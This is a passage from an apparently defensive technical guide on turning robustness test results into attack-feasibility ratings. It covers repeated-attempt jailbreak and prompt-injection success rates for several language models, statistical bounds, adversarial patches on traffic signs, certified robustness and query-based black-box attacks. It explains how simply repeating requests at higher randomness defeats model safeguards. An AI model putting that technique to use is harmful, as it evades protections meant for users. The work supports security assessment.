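For most real targets, the chance that an attempt succeeds varies by input. If pᵢ is the chance for input i, the expected share of inputs broken after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. This is never higher than the figure the formula gives for the average chance. If half the inputs have a 10% chance and half have none, the average chance is 5%, but no number of attempts will break more than half the inputs.

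Using the average success rate is cautious when the attacker is stuck with a randomly chosen input, but it can seriously underestimate an attacker who picks the weakest input or learns from failures. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, in which each attempt builds on the last.

### What a test has to record

An overall success rate of 5% fits both readings, so a tester has to attack the same inputs repeatedly and count the successes on each one to tell the readings apart. In a test with 20 attempts on each of 100 images, for example, 100 of the 2,000 attempts might succeed. If every attempt had a 5% chance, the attack should have succeeded at least once on about 64 images. If the attack always works on 5% of the images and never on the rest, all the successes come from five images, with 20 each.

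The average can also stay the same while the counts for individual inputs change. Chouldechova and colleagues asked two Llama 2 models 100 harmful questions under 49 settings and took 49 answers per question under each setting. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% under most settings. But the share of questions with at least one success in 49 answers rose as they made the output more random. Many questions became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others moved from almost no chance to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries more likely for those questions.

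Besides the counts for each input, the record should include the number of attempts allowed, the stopping rule, and whether an attempt could use the results of earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues also ask for the number of parallel searches, any other models and tools used, and the attacker's access to the target. They recommend plotting success against the number of attempts. Missing records are hard to replace, and Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

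An attack and its baseline need the same number of attempts for their success rates to be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another, but the first had 392 tries per request and the second had one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

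They also sent unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a higher randomness setting, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, although the judges were not identical. This affects the expertise part of a feasibility rating as well as the time part. An analyst who assumes that the attacker needs a sophisticated jailbreak may assign points for a proficient attacker or an expert, when a layman who can change the randomness setting would do almost as well by repeating the request.

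### Success over many attempts

Some developers now publish how attack success rates rise with the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the spring of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta showed results for repeated attempts.

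The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in the table below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested in a graphical interface without safeguards, come from VentureBeat. Anthropic published the other two rows. The last column shows what the formula would give if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

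| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. The last two rows share a benchmark but still aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and used the public versions of the others, which may have had safeguards. Anthropic has since reported in its *System Card* (2026) that a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, does about as well as Opus 5 or better on all of the company's prompt injection tests.

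In every row, repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why this happens. They analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests and found that each request followed the formula for independent attempts. The average over all requests rose more slowly, because some had such a tiny chance of success that they held out for thousands of attempts. For most models they found

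−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants for the model and the type of attack. When success is already high, the left side is roughly the share of requests that still hold out. With b = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another fourfold increase. For a single request, by contrast, a fixed number of additional attempts halves the chance that it holds out. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow the slower curve. Every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, so there was no group of very resistant requests to hold back the average.

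Researchers disagree about how far such a curve can be extended. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the average doesn't follow a clean power law, so an analyst shouldn't use a curve measured over 100 attempts to predict the result of 10,000. The number of test scenarios also limits precision. VentureBeat's 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 matches 11 out of 14, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its later computer-use test. If the earlier test had the same number, a successful attack in one more scenario would have raised the figure by about seven percentage points.

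### When no attack succeeds

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the chance of success is zero. After n independent failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that would still produce such a clean run one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero successes in 50 trials leaves an upper bound of about 6%, and zero in 1,000 leaves about 0.3%.

The bound also depends on whether n counts scenarios or attempts. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards on in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts each, and recorded no successful injections. If n is the number of scenarios, the bound is 2.3%, so up to 2.3% of similar scenarios might still fail within ten attempts. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give 0.2%, but ten attempts on a scenario that never fails provide little evidence about other scenarios. Both bounds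 also assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the product will face, but Anthropic selected them.

A model that resists every request when asked once can still fail when the requests are repeated. Nguyen and colleagues first gave a model 50 requests once each, and none of their three judges found a success. They then asked each request 100 times, and half the requests succeeded at least once according to the strictest automatic judge. The two results are compatible because the first test only bounded the success rate at 6% per answer, and a rate of 0.7% is enough for a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 answers.

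If p is at its upper bound after n clean trials, an attacker who makes n attempts has a 95% chance of success. A thousand clean trials therefore don't rule out an attacker who succeeds within a thousand attempts. At ten minutes per attempt, around the clock, a thousand attempts take just under a week, which scores 1 point for elapsed time. To show in this way that repeated attempts would take longer than a month, the tester would need about 4,300 clean trials.

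These calculations cover only the kind of attack the tester tried. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, comments that 6,000 failed attempts provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The formula would put the bound at 0.05%, but only for further attempts like those 6,000. A low rate may mean that the attack was weak.

### Using a success rate in a rating

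An analyst can use a success rate to check whether an attack path works at all. The analyst should use the threat scenario to set the required success rate before anyone looks at the results. Causing one misreading somewhere in a city requires only a very low rate, while making most cars misread a particular sign requires a high rate on that sign. If the attack can't meet the requirement within the attempts available, it doesn't complete the path, and the analyst must rate a stronger attack or another route. After a test with few or no successes, the analyst should compare the requirement with the upper bound on the success rate, not the observed rate.

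If the path works but not every time, the success rate can serve as a multiplier on the attacker's time. An attack with chance p takes 1/p attempts on average. To succeed with probability q, the attacker needs

k = log(1 − q) ÷ log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For p = 5% that is 20 attempts on average, but 59 for a 95% chance, so the analyst should say which figure the rating uses. The table below uses 95% and the points for elapsed time in ISO/SAE 21434's example table.

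| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Ten minutes per attempt | One attempt a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50 minutes: 0 points | 5 days: 1 point |
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours: 0 points | 59 days: 17 points |
| 0.5% | 598 | 4 days: 1 point | 20 months: 19 points |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 6 weeks: 17 points | 16 years: 19 points |

Only the time for steps that the attacker repeats should be multiplied by the number of attempts. If computing a pattern takes two weeks and each attempt takes ten minutes, 59 attempts at a 5% success rate add about ten hours, and the elapsed time still scores 4 points. Multiplying the two weeks by 59 would give more than two years.

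The multiplier also assumes that failures cost nothing but time. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Suppose each failed attempt ends the attack with probability d, because someone notices and removes the sign. The chance of ever succeeding is then

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p = 5% and d = 10%, this is 34%, however patient the attacker is. The obstacle is the limited number of tries, which the analyst should rate under window of opportunity and not again under elapsed time.

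### Why direct bands fail

A lookup rule based on attack success rate would be much quicker. It might rate feasibility as high if the success rate is above 50%, medium if it is from 20% to 50%, and lower below that. Two analysts with the same test report would always reach the same rating, although it could be the wrong one. This consistency is a real advantage because attack-potential ratings have a reputation for inconsistency.

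An attack with a 5% success rate needs an expert (6 points) and scores zero on knowledge, access and equipment. If each attempt takes ten minutes, the total is 6 points and the feasibility is high, but at one attempt a day the total is 23 and the feasibility is low. Rating feasibility by success-rate band would assign both cases the same level.

Testers can also choose conditions that move a result into almost any band. Brendel and colleagues set the perturbation budget separately for each model, so that the best attack would leave it with roughly 50% accuracy. This makes sense for comparing attacks, because differences are easiest to see in the middle of the scale. One widely used attack left two of their models with 53.4% and 50.2% accuracy. The budget was a third of the full range of pixel values for the model that read handwritten digits, and 0.06% of the range for the model that classified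 photographs. Both results would fall in the same band, although the changes allowed for the photograph classifier were about 550 times smaller.

The number of attempts has a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.6 would move from the lowest band to the highest if testers made 200 attempts instead of one. Switching from single messages to longer conversations can raise or lower the success rate, so analysts can't apply a standard correction. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% against Amazon's Nova Micro.

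Percentage thresholds are easier to defend when the test stays the same. Cisco's researchers suggest a manual review if attack success rates against a model differ by more than 15 percentage points between single messages and conversations. This threshold is a reason to investigate and isn't meant to measure the attacker's effort. Biometric pass marks also rely on fixed conditions, since the laboratory chooses the grade of fake before it counts successes.

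## Perturbation budgets and certified radii

A perturbation budget and a certified radius each describe a set of changes to an input. Testers search the set for changes that fool the model, while a certificate proves that no change in the set fools the model on one particular input. Before using either figure, an analyst has to check whether the set includes every change the attacker on this attack path can make. If it doesn't, a good result does not support a lower feasibility rating.

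### The containment question

Suppose the attack path involves putting a sticker on a road sign, and the manufacturer has tested the camera's classifier by allowing small changes to every pixel. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, which the test didn't cover, so resistance to small changes is no evidence of resistance to stickers. A successful attack in this test wouldn't show that a sticker would work either, because the attack would have altered the sky and the trees behind the sign, which a sticker can't do.

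Good and bad results therefore carry over under different conditions:

- Resistance carries over if every change the attacker can make lies inside the tested set.
- A successful attack carries over if the attacker can make the change that succeeded.

An attacker who has broken into the car's software can set every pixel to any value. This attacker can use every attack that succeeded in testing, but can also exceed a small budget, so resistance within that budget gives little protection. A small budget is more realistic when a person also sees the image, as when a moderator checks uploaded pictures, because the attacker then has to keep the changes too faint to notice.

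### What the budgets allow

Each pixel of a colour image has three values, which run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after scaling. With the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower every value by up to 0.031 on the scaled range, which is about 3% of that range.

An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can choose between a faint change everywhere and a strong change in a few places. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 is enough to shift one value by all 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps, or 1,000 values by 8.

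A patch budget limits the area and leaves the content free:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · s

Here M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and s is whatever the attacker prints there. Testers usually state the budget as a share of the image. For large photographs, *CertMask* (2025), which describes a defence against patches, uses squares covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels.

The table compares three changes to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

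| Change | Largest change to one value | ℓ2 size | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 0.03 | 12 | 100% |
| Sticker on 2% of the pixels, shifting their values by 0.5 | 0.5 | 27 | 2% |
| Whole image darkened by 0.1 | 0.1 | 39 | 100% |

Of the three changes, darkening the image is the largest in the ℓ2 norm, but a passing cloud can cause it. A norm measures the distance between two images, which has no fixed relation to how hard it is to turn one into the other.

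The perturbation budget, ε, is the tester's assumption and doesn't measure the attacker's effort. In software, an attacker can go from 4/255 to 16/255 by editing one number. With a printed sticker, the effort depends on the printer, the size of the sheet and access to the sign, none of which ε measures. An analyst therefore has to base points for equipment or time on what it takes to apply the change, and can't assign more just because the attack needed a larger ε.

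### Robustness curves and smallest changes

To plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, testers can run an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change found for image x, then

robust accuracy at budget ε = (inputs with d(x) > ε) ÷ (all inputs)

where d(x) is zero for images that the model already misreads. From such a curve, an analyst can read off the size of change needed for the success rate that the threat scenario requires.

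*A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) gives the example of two models that both have a robust accuracy of 0% at the same budget. One resists every change just below the budget, while the other has no resistance at all. The average smallest change needed to cause a misclassification is therefore very different for the two models, but robust accuracy at that single budget doesn't show the difference.

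An attack that searches poorly overestimates the smallest change needed to alter a model's label. Siedel and colleagues found that several attacks in a popular open-source toolbox kept going after the label had changed and used up the whole budget, so their results would make a model look more robust than it is. Siedel and colleagues also computed a score called CLEVER, which uses random samples to estimate a lower limit on the smallest change. An analyst shouldn't accept this estimate as a certified radius, which it resembles, because it comes with no guarantee.

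The curves of two models can cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) computed curves for 30 hardened classifiers, 20 trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and 10 on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). In two pairs of models, the one that was ahead at the usual benchmark budget fell behind at larger budgets.

| Images and norm | Benchmark budget | Accuracy at that budget | Ahead at larger budgets |
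|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | C19: 70.3%; C9: 58.9% | C9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | I3: 54.1%; I1: 45.3% | I1 |

A lead of 11 points at the benchmark budget therefore did not guarantee a lead against an attacker who can make larger changes. Reversals like those Dong and colleagues found in 2019 still happen with recent models and stronger attacks. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 models on CIFAR-10 across a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking. One likely reason is that developers often train a model against one fixed budget, usually the benchmark's.

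The choice of norm can matter more than the size of the budget. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first in the ℓ∞ norm kept 66.7% accuracy at 8/255. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, it kept only 7.8% at a budget of 12, which is enough to switch 12 of the image's 3,072 values from minimum to maximum. An analyst who saw only the 66.7% might wrongly conclude that the model resists large changes to a few values.

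These curves come from white-box attacks that follow the model's gradients, so they could overrate a defence that hides its gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding patch and black-box attacks to the pool.

### From image files to road signs

The changes an attacker can make to a physical object depend on printers, glue, weather and the position of the camera. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied how hard it is to carry out one such attack. They used the white-box form of GRAPHITE, a published method for computing patches that make a classifier misread a traffic sign.

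GRAPHITE starts with a patch that can cover the whole image and adjusts it until it works on at least 80% of a set of altered views, such as tilted or darker ones. It then repeatedly removes the areas that matter least and recomputes the patch. When the attack stops working, it returns the last successful patch.

Hamon and Junklewitz first tested reproducibility, meaning whether a competent outsider can repeat the attack from the published description and code. The paper describing the attack left out several settings, and they had to fix faults in the code. Their version worked on 75.4% of the altered views on average, close to the original's 77.5%. With a different set of alterations, the average fell to 55.0%. They suspect that the attack is partly fitted to the alterations its designers chose.

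They then tested applicability, or whether the attack still works under conditions the attacker can't control. In simulation, its average success was 70% without further disturbances and 23% when they changed the perspective. When they also rotated the patch slightly, altered its hue, and changed the image's brightness and saturation, it fell to between 7% and 18%, depending on the direction of those changes.

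Finally, they printed patches on ordinary A4 paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack was fairly robust to changes in lighting, but a small change in camera angle could determine whether it worked. They assessed this test qualitatively and reported no success rate.

Hamon and Junklewitz write that they could not reproduce the research results and set up a stable process for making robust patches, but also that they reproduced the published results at considerable cost. These statements are consistent if the success refers to the digital figures and the failure to the physical patches.

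Their study is more useful for a feasibility rating than most robustness tests because it describes the work involved:

| Finding | Factor it informs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| People with expertise in AI and security had difficulty | Specialist expertise | Applies to the first attacker; a working public tool would lower it |
| Missing settings and faulty code cost considerable programming time | Elapsed time | The study gives no number of days or weeks |
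| Success depended on the angle, the distance and exact placement | Window of opportunity | The laboratory did not reproduce traffic or weather |
| Two professional graphics cards, an office printer and plain paper | Equipment | Prices and computing power change |
| The attack used the model's internals | Knowledge of the item | A carmaker's model may be harder to obtain |

Most of the difficulty with the code arises during identification, and a later attacker who receives a finished patch would avoid that difficulty. Every attacker would still face the sensitivity to angle and placement. Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that such attacks aren't easy on real roads without significant resources and knowledge, and that simpler changes to a sign might have a similar effect.

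More recent results are less reassuring for carmakers. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports drive-by tests against sign recognition in production cars from leading brands. The researchers drove each car past the attack ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. In 97% of the runs, the car's display showed the sign the researchers intended, such as a speed limit of 5 km/h.

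This result means that an analyst can't use the 2023 findings as evidence that physical attacks in general are infeasible. It doesn't refute the study of GRAPHITE, since it came from a small test of a different attack in good weather. The 97% figure also doesn't show how long the researchers took to develop the attack, which an analyst would need to know for the rating.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) physically tested printed signs with adversarial patches along their edges at several distances and angles, but the A4 prints were much smaller than real signs. A sign 20 cm wide photographed from 3 metres fills as much of the picture as a 60 cm sign at 9 metres, so the tested distances must be scaled up before they are compared with the distances at which a car's vision system recognises a sign.

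### The radius from randomised smoothing

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it also covers changes that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing is the most flexible way to obtain one for a large model. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each value in every copy, and returns the label that f gives most often.

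Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker can move the input before the majority label can change. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the classifier f returns A for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The attacker adds a change δ to the image. The proof uses no information about f except p, so it must hold for the worst classifier that fits p.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the attacker moves the centre of the cloud by δ. The points furthest in the direction opposite to δ lose the largest fraction of their probability. The worst classifier labels these points A and all others B. Its boundary is a plane perpendicular to δ.

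Before the move, a share p of the cloud lies behind this plane, so the plane is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. After the move, the share with label A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ ÷ σ)

The vote is tied when the centre of the cloud reaches the plane. Label A therefore keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

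R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The formula also works for more than two labels if B stands for all the others combined. Cohen and colleagues showed that, in the two-label case, p and σ alone can't support a larger radius. An attack just outside R may still fail, because the real classifier may be more robust than the worst one consistent with p and σ.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over them, each value moves by 0.64 ÷ √150,528 = 0.0017, or about 0.4/255. This is also the largest ℓ∞ budget the certificate fully covers, about a tenth of the 4/255 that benchmarks use for ImageNet.

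A sticker that covers 2% of the pixels changes about 3,010 values. If it shifts each value by 0.5, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is 0.5 × √3,010, or about 27, which is about 43 times the certified radius.

More noise would not make a certified radius of 27 achievable. The certificate relies on a finite number of noisy copies, so p can never be exactly 1, even if every copy gets the same label. With 100,000 copies and the usual confidence level, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. A radius of 27 would need a σ of about 7, or seven times the range from black to white, and no sign would be recognisable under that much noise.

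### Failure probability and the share of inputs certified

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower limit in the formula, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is too large. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) allows the same chance of error with 10,000 copies. This chance applies to each certificate separately, so up to one in 1,000 certificates might be expected to be wrong. For most feasibility ratings, this risk is minor compared with the risk that an attacker goes outside the certified set.

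Computing time limits how many inputs a manufacturer can certify. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. A manufacturer will usually certify a sample of test images, and the analyst then has to judge whether they resemble the inputs the product will receive.

A car can't label 100,000 noisy copies of every video frame, so the deployed model would have to use far fewer. If the vote among the copies is too close, the model abstains. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. They note that an attacker may be able to force abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. If the damage scenario is that the car misses a stop sign, an abstention may be enough for the attacker, and the certificate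 does not rule out abstentions.

Certified accuracy summarizes a model's results on a test set as the share of inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The measure requires correct classification because misclassified inputs can also get certificates. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that these include inputs an attacker has already altered, so a certificate issued during deployment doesn't show that the input is clean.

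Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. In 2019, the best ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Some researchers report the average certified radius instead, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports both. The average is less useful for a rating, because a few inputs with large radii can raise it even when many inputs have no certified radius.

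*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. The new method replaces the model near each input with a linear approximation, so an analyst should ask whether the guarantee holds for the model itself.

Even if the 81.0% is sound, a radius of 3.0 allows an attacker to change only three values across their full range. A 5 by 5 pixel patch that shifts each of its 75 values by 0.5 has an ℓ1 size of 37.5.

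### Certificates against patches

A certificate designed for patches applies directly to the sticker. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, hides parts of the image and checks whether the label stays the same. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses PatchCleanser on German traffic signs. The patch is a single square covering 2.4% of the image, and 36 square masks are arranged so that at least one completely hides it wherever the attacker puts it.

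To certify a clean image, the program applies every mask and every pair of masks to it, a total of 666 combinations. If the classifier gives the correct label every time, no patch of the permitted size can change the defence's output. On an attacked image, the classifier gives the correct label when a mask hides the patch, and adding any other mask doesn't change that label. If a different mask leaves the patch visible and the classifier gives a wrong label, the defence adds further masks. One of them hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the defence rejects the wrong one.

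The requirement is hard to meet for road signs. With ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% of the test images for a small classifier and 4.8% for a larger one. A mask over the centre of a sign can hide the digits, so that a limit of 30 looks like a limit of 80. For the small classifier, they could certify none of the 651 speed-limit signs. An analyst rating an attack that makes a classifier misread a speed limit would need the speed-limit figure, since an average over all signs can obscure a complete failure on the relevant ones.

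After they trained the classifiers on images with the same masks, certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. They also attacked the models with computed patches, and the larger model kept 85.7% accuracy. But they computed the patches against the classifier without the defence, so a better attack might lower that figure. On the same test images, the larger model's accuracy under the worst permitted patches lies between the certified 60.0% and the 85.7% measured under this attack. They used 2,000 images, trained each model once and didn't print any patches.

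For comparison, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives PatchCleanser's original result on ImageNet as 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. Only 12% of images had a certified ℓ2 radius of 3.0, which is a striking difference even though the models and methods were not the same. The patch certificate relies on the attacker having to stay in one small area.

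Certified accuracy is easy to confuse with two related guarantees. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) deals with certified detection, where the defence guarantees a warning if a patch changes the label but doesn't recover the correct label. The car then needs a safe response to the warning. *MRCert* (2026) also measures how often the patched image would receive a certificate. This is closer to what a product needs on the road, where it has no clean copy of the image to check.

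### Errors in certificates

A certificate is a proof about a mathematical model, and the software can behave differently from that model. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in a published certification program: two programming errors and one flaw caused by the limited precision of computer arithmetic. One of the programming errors made the program certify non-robust outputs from networks with very small weights, even at a radius of 1.58. An attacker could publish a network built to trigger this error, and anyone who checked it with the program would get false certificates.

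Rounding alone is probably a smaller problem for ordinary models. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) explains that rounding can produce a false certificate only if the errors exceed the margin by which the input passed the check. In the normally trained models it examined, the errors were very small, and most certified images passed by a comfortable margin.

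The mathematics can also be wrong or incomplete. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examined a manuscript on AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards some noisy copies before counting the votes. The manuscript's theorem calculates the radius from the share of votes among the remaining copies, but the proof concerns the probability that a copy both remains and gets the label.

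The difference can be large. Suppose half the copies remain, and 90% of these get label A. With σ = 0.5, the theorem's probabilities give a radius of 0.64. The proof's probabilities, 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B, give a radius of only 0.38 under the general form of the smoothing formula, (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)).

Analysts can't be expected to check such proofs, but they can reasonably ask which program issued the certificates, whether anyone independent has examined that program, and whether the shipped product runs the same classifier. A certificate for a smoothed model no longer applies if the manufacturer removes the smoothing to save computing time.

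### Certificates and effort points

If a certificate covers every change the attacker on a path can make, the path can't succeed on that input, apart from the small failure probability. The analyst can then rule out the path for that input without estimating time or expertise. This conclusion is stronger than an attack test can support, but it applies only to certified inputs. With 60% certified accuracy, an attacker who can choose between signs may look for one among the remaining 40%. If the attacker needs a specific sign, the analyst should ask for certificates on images of that sign, taken from the distances and angles at which cars will see it.

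If the attacker can use a perturbation outside the certified set, the certificate adds no points. In the example table of ISO/SAE 21434, an attack that takes an expert a month and faces no other obstacle scores 10 points, so its feasibility is high. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64 doesn't make a sticker harder to design, print or attach, so a sticker attack would still score 10. Patch certificates have similar limits. The one for traffic signs covers a single square, so an attacker could use two stickers, a larger one, or a strip along the edge, often with almost no extra effort.

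A larger radius arguably deserves some credit anyway, because it forces the attacker to make larger changes, which people may notice more easily. Cullen and colleagues accept part of this argument when they call the size of the certified region a reliable proxy for detectability and for the attacker's cost. Elsewhere in the paper, they reject the idea that a certificate measures effort, partly because an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to guide the search.

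The case for giving an attack a lower feasibility rating because it needs a large perturbation is strongest when somebody inspects the input and would act on a visible change. The analyst should then score the inspection as an obstacle under window of opportunity, with evidence of how large a change the inspectors notice. Without an inspection, people may see a change and still not act on it. For example, a driver who passes a sign with an odd sticker has little reason to do anything about it.

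## Query counts and running time

An attacker without a copy of the model can submit inputs and use the model's answers to find a change that causes an error. The number of these queries is the figure in a robustness report closest to what the elapsed-time factor measures. The analyst still has to find out how many queries the deployed system allows, how fast it answers them, and how it reacts to suspicious ones.

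### How an attack uses its queries

Suppose a classifier gives the label "stop" a score of 80% and its second choice 15%. A score-based attacker makes a small random change to the image, submits it, and keeps the change if the gap between the two scores shrinks. The label flips when the second score overtakes the first. Almost every query provides some information, because the gap shows whether the last change helped.

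A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label, such as "stop", and small changes to the original image usually don't change it. Most of these attacks therefore start with a large change that produces a wrong label. They search along the line between the changed image and the original for the decision boundary, where the label flips. Then they test small variations around that point to find a direction in which the boundary is closer to the original, and repeat the search.

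*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which describes a defence against score-based attacks, reports that the strongest of these attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands. Newer decision-based attacks have narrowed this gap. The first decision-based attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). That paper also tested later attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. HopSkipJump took a median of 1,752 queries to reach a median ℓ2 change of 10, and RayS took 328 to reach an ℓ∞ change of 8/255. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed a median of 39 queries on the same type of model, but it was allowed a larger ℓ∞ change of 0.05, or about 13/255.

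A manufacturer gains less than it used to by hiding or scrambling the scores, because the attacker can use the labels instead. As long as the labels stay reliable, the query count can't rise above what a decision-based attack needs.

### Reading a query count

A query count should be reported with a success rate and a perturbation budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it stays within both a query limit and a perturbation limit. *Back in Black* (2021) points out in a comparison of black-box attacks that other papers don't enforce a query limit, so a reported success rate of 100% may apply only to an attacker who can make unlimited queries.

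The table gives recent results for untargeted, decision-based attacks. The last three rows come from *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024), whose method also uses a substitute model.

| Target | Largest change | Success within 100 queries | Success within 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ∞ 0.05 | 66.0% | 97.5% |
| CLIP, a large vision-language model, ObjectNet | ℓ∞ 0.05 | 50.0% | 78.5% |
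| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% of the image's ℓ2 norm | 38.4% | 82.0% |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | 10% of the image's ℓ2 norm | 33.8% | 55.2% |
| ResNet-18 with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 10% of the image's ℓ2 norm | not reported | 22.5% |

Average and median query counts can be misleading because testers often calculate them over successful attacks only. Liu and colleagues tested their own attack and one version of an older attack with a limit of 1,000 queries. The older attack had a median of 8 queries and theirs had a median of 36, but the older attack succeeded on 22% of the images, compared with 97.5% for theirs. The older attack's median is low because it excludes the 78% of images on which the attack failed.

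The query limit at which an attack reaches the required success rate is more informative than the median query count. For the ResNet-50 in the table, Liu and colleagues reached 55% success within 50 queries and 75% within 200. The median is also a poor guide when the attacker has to use one particular input. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 59 black-box attacks and found that images far from the decision boundary needed more queries across various kinds of query-based attack.

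### From queries to days

If the system permits r queries per unit of time and imposes L lockouts of length w during the attack, then

time spent on queries = (number of queries ÷ r) + L × w

At one query a second without lockouts, 10,000 queries take 2 hours and 47 minutes, which scores zero points for elapsed time in ISO/SAE 21434's example table. At 100 queries a day they take 100 days, which scores 17 points. If the attack also needs an expert (6 points) and every other factor scores zero, its feasibility is high in the first case and low in the second. Only the query rate differs between the two cases, so the rating depends on the interface as well as the model.

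| Queries | One a second | One a minute | 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 39 seconds: 0 points | 39 minutes: 0 points | less than a day: 0 points |
| 328 | 5 minutes: 0 points | 5 hours: 0 points | 4 days: 1 point |
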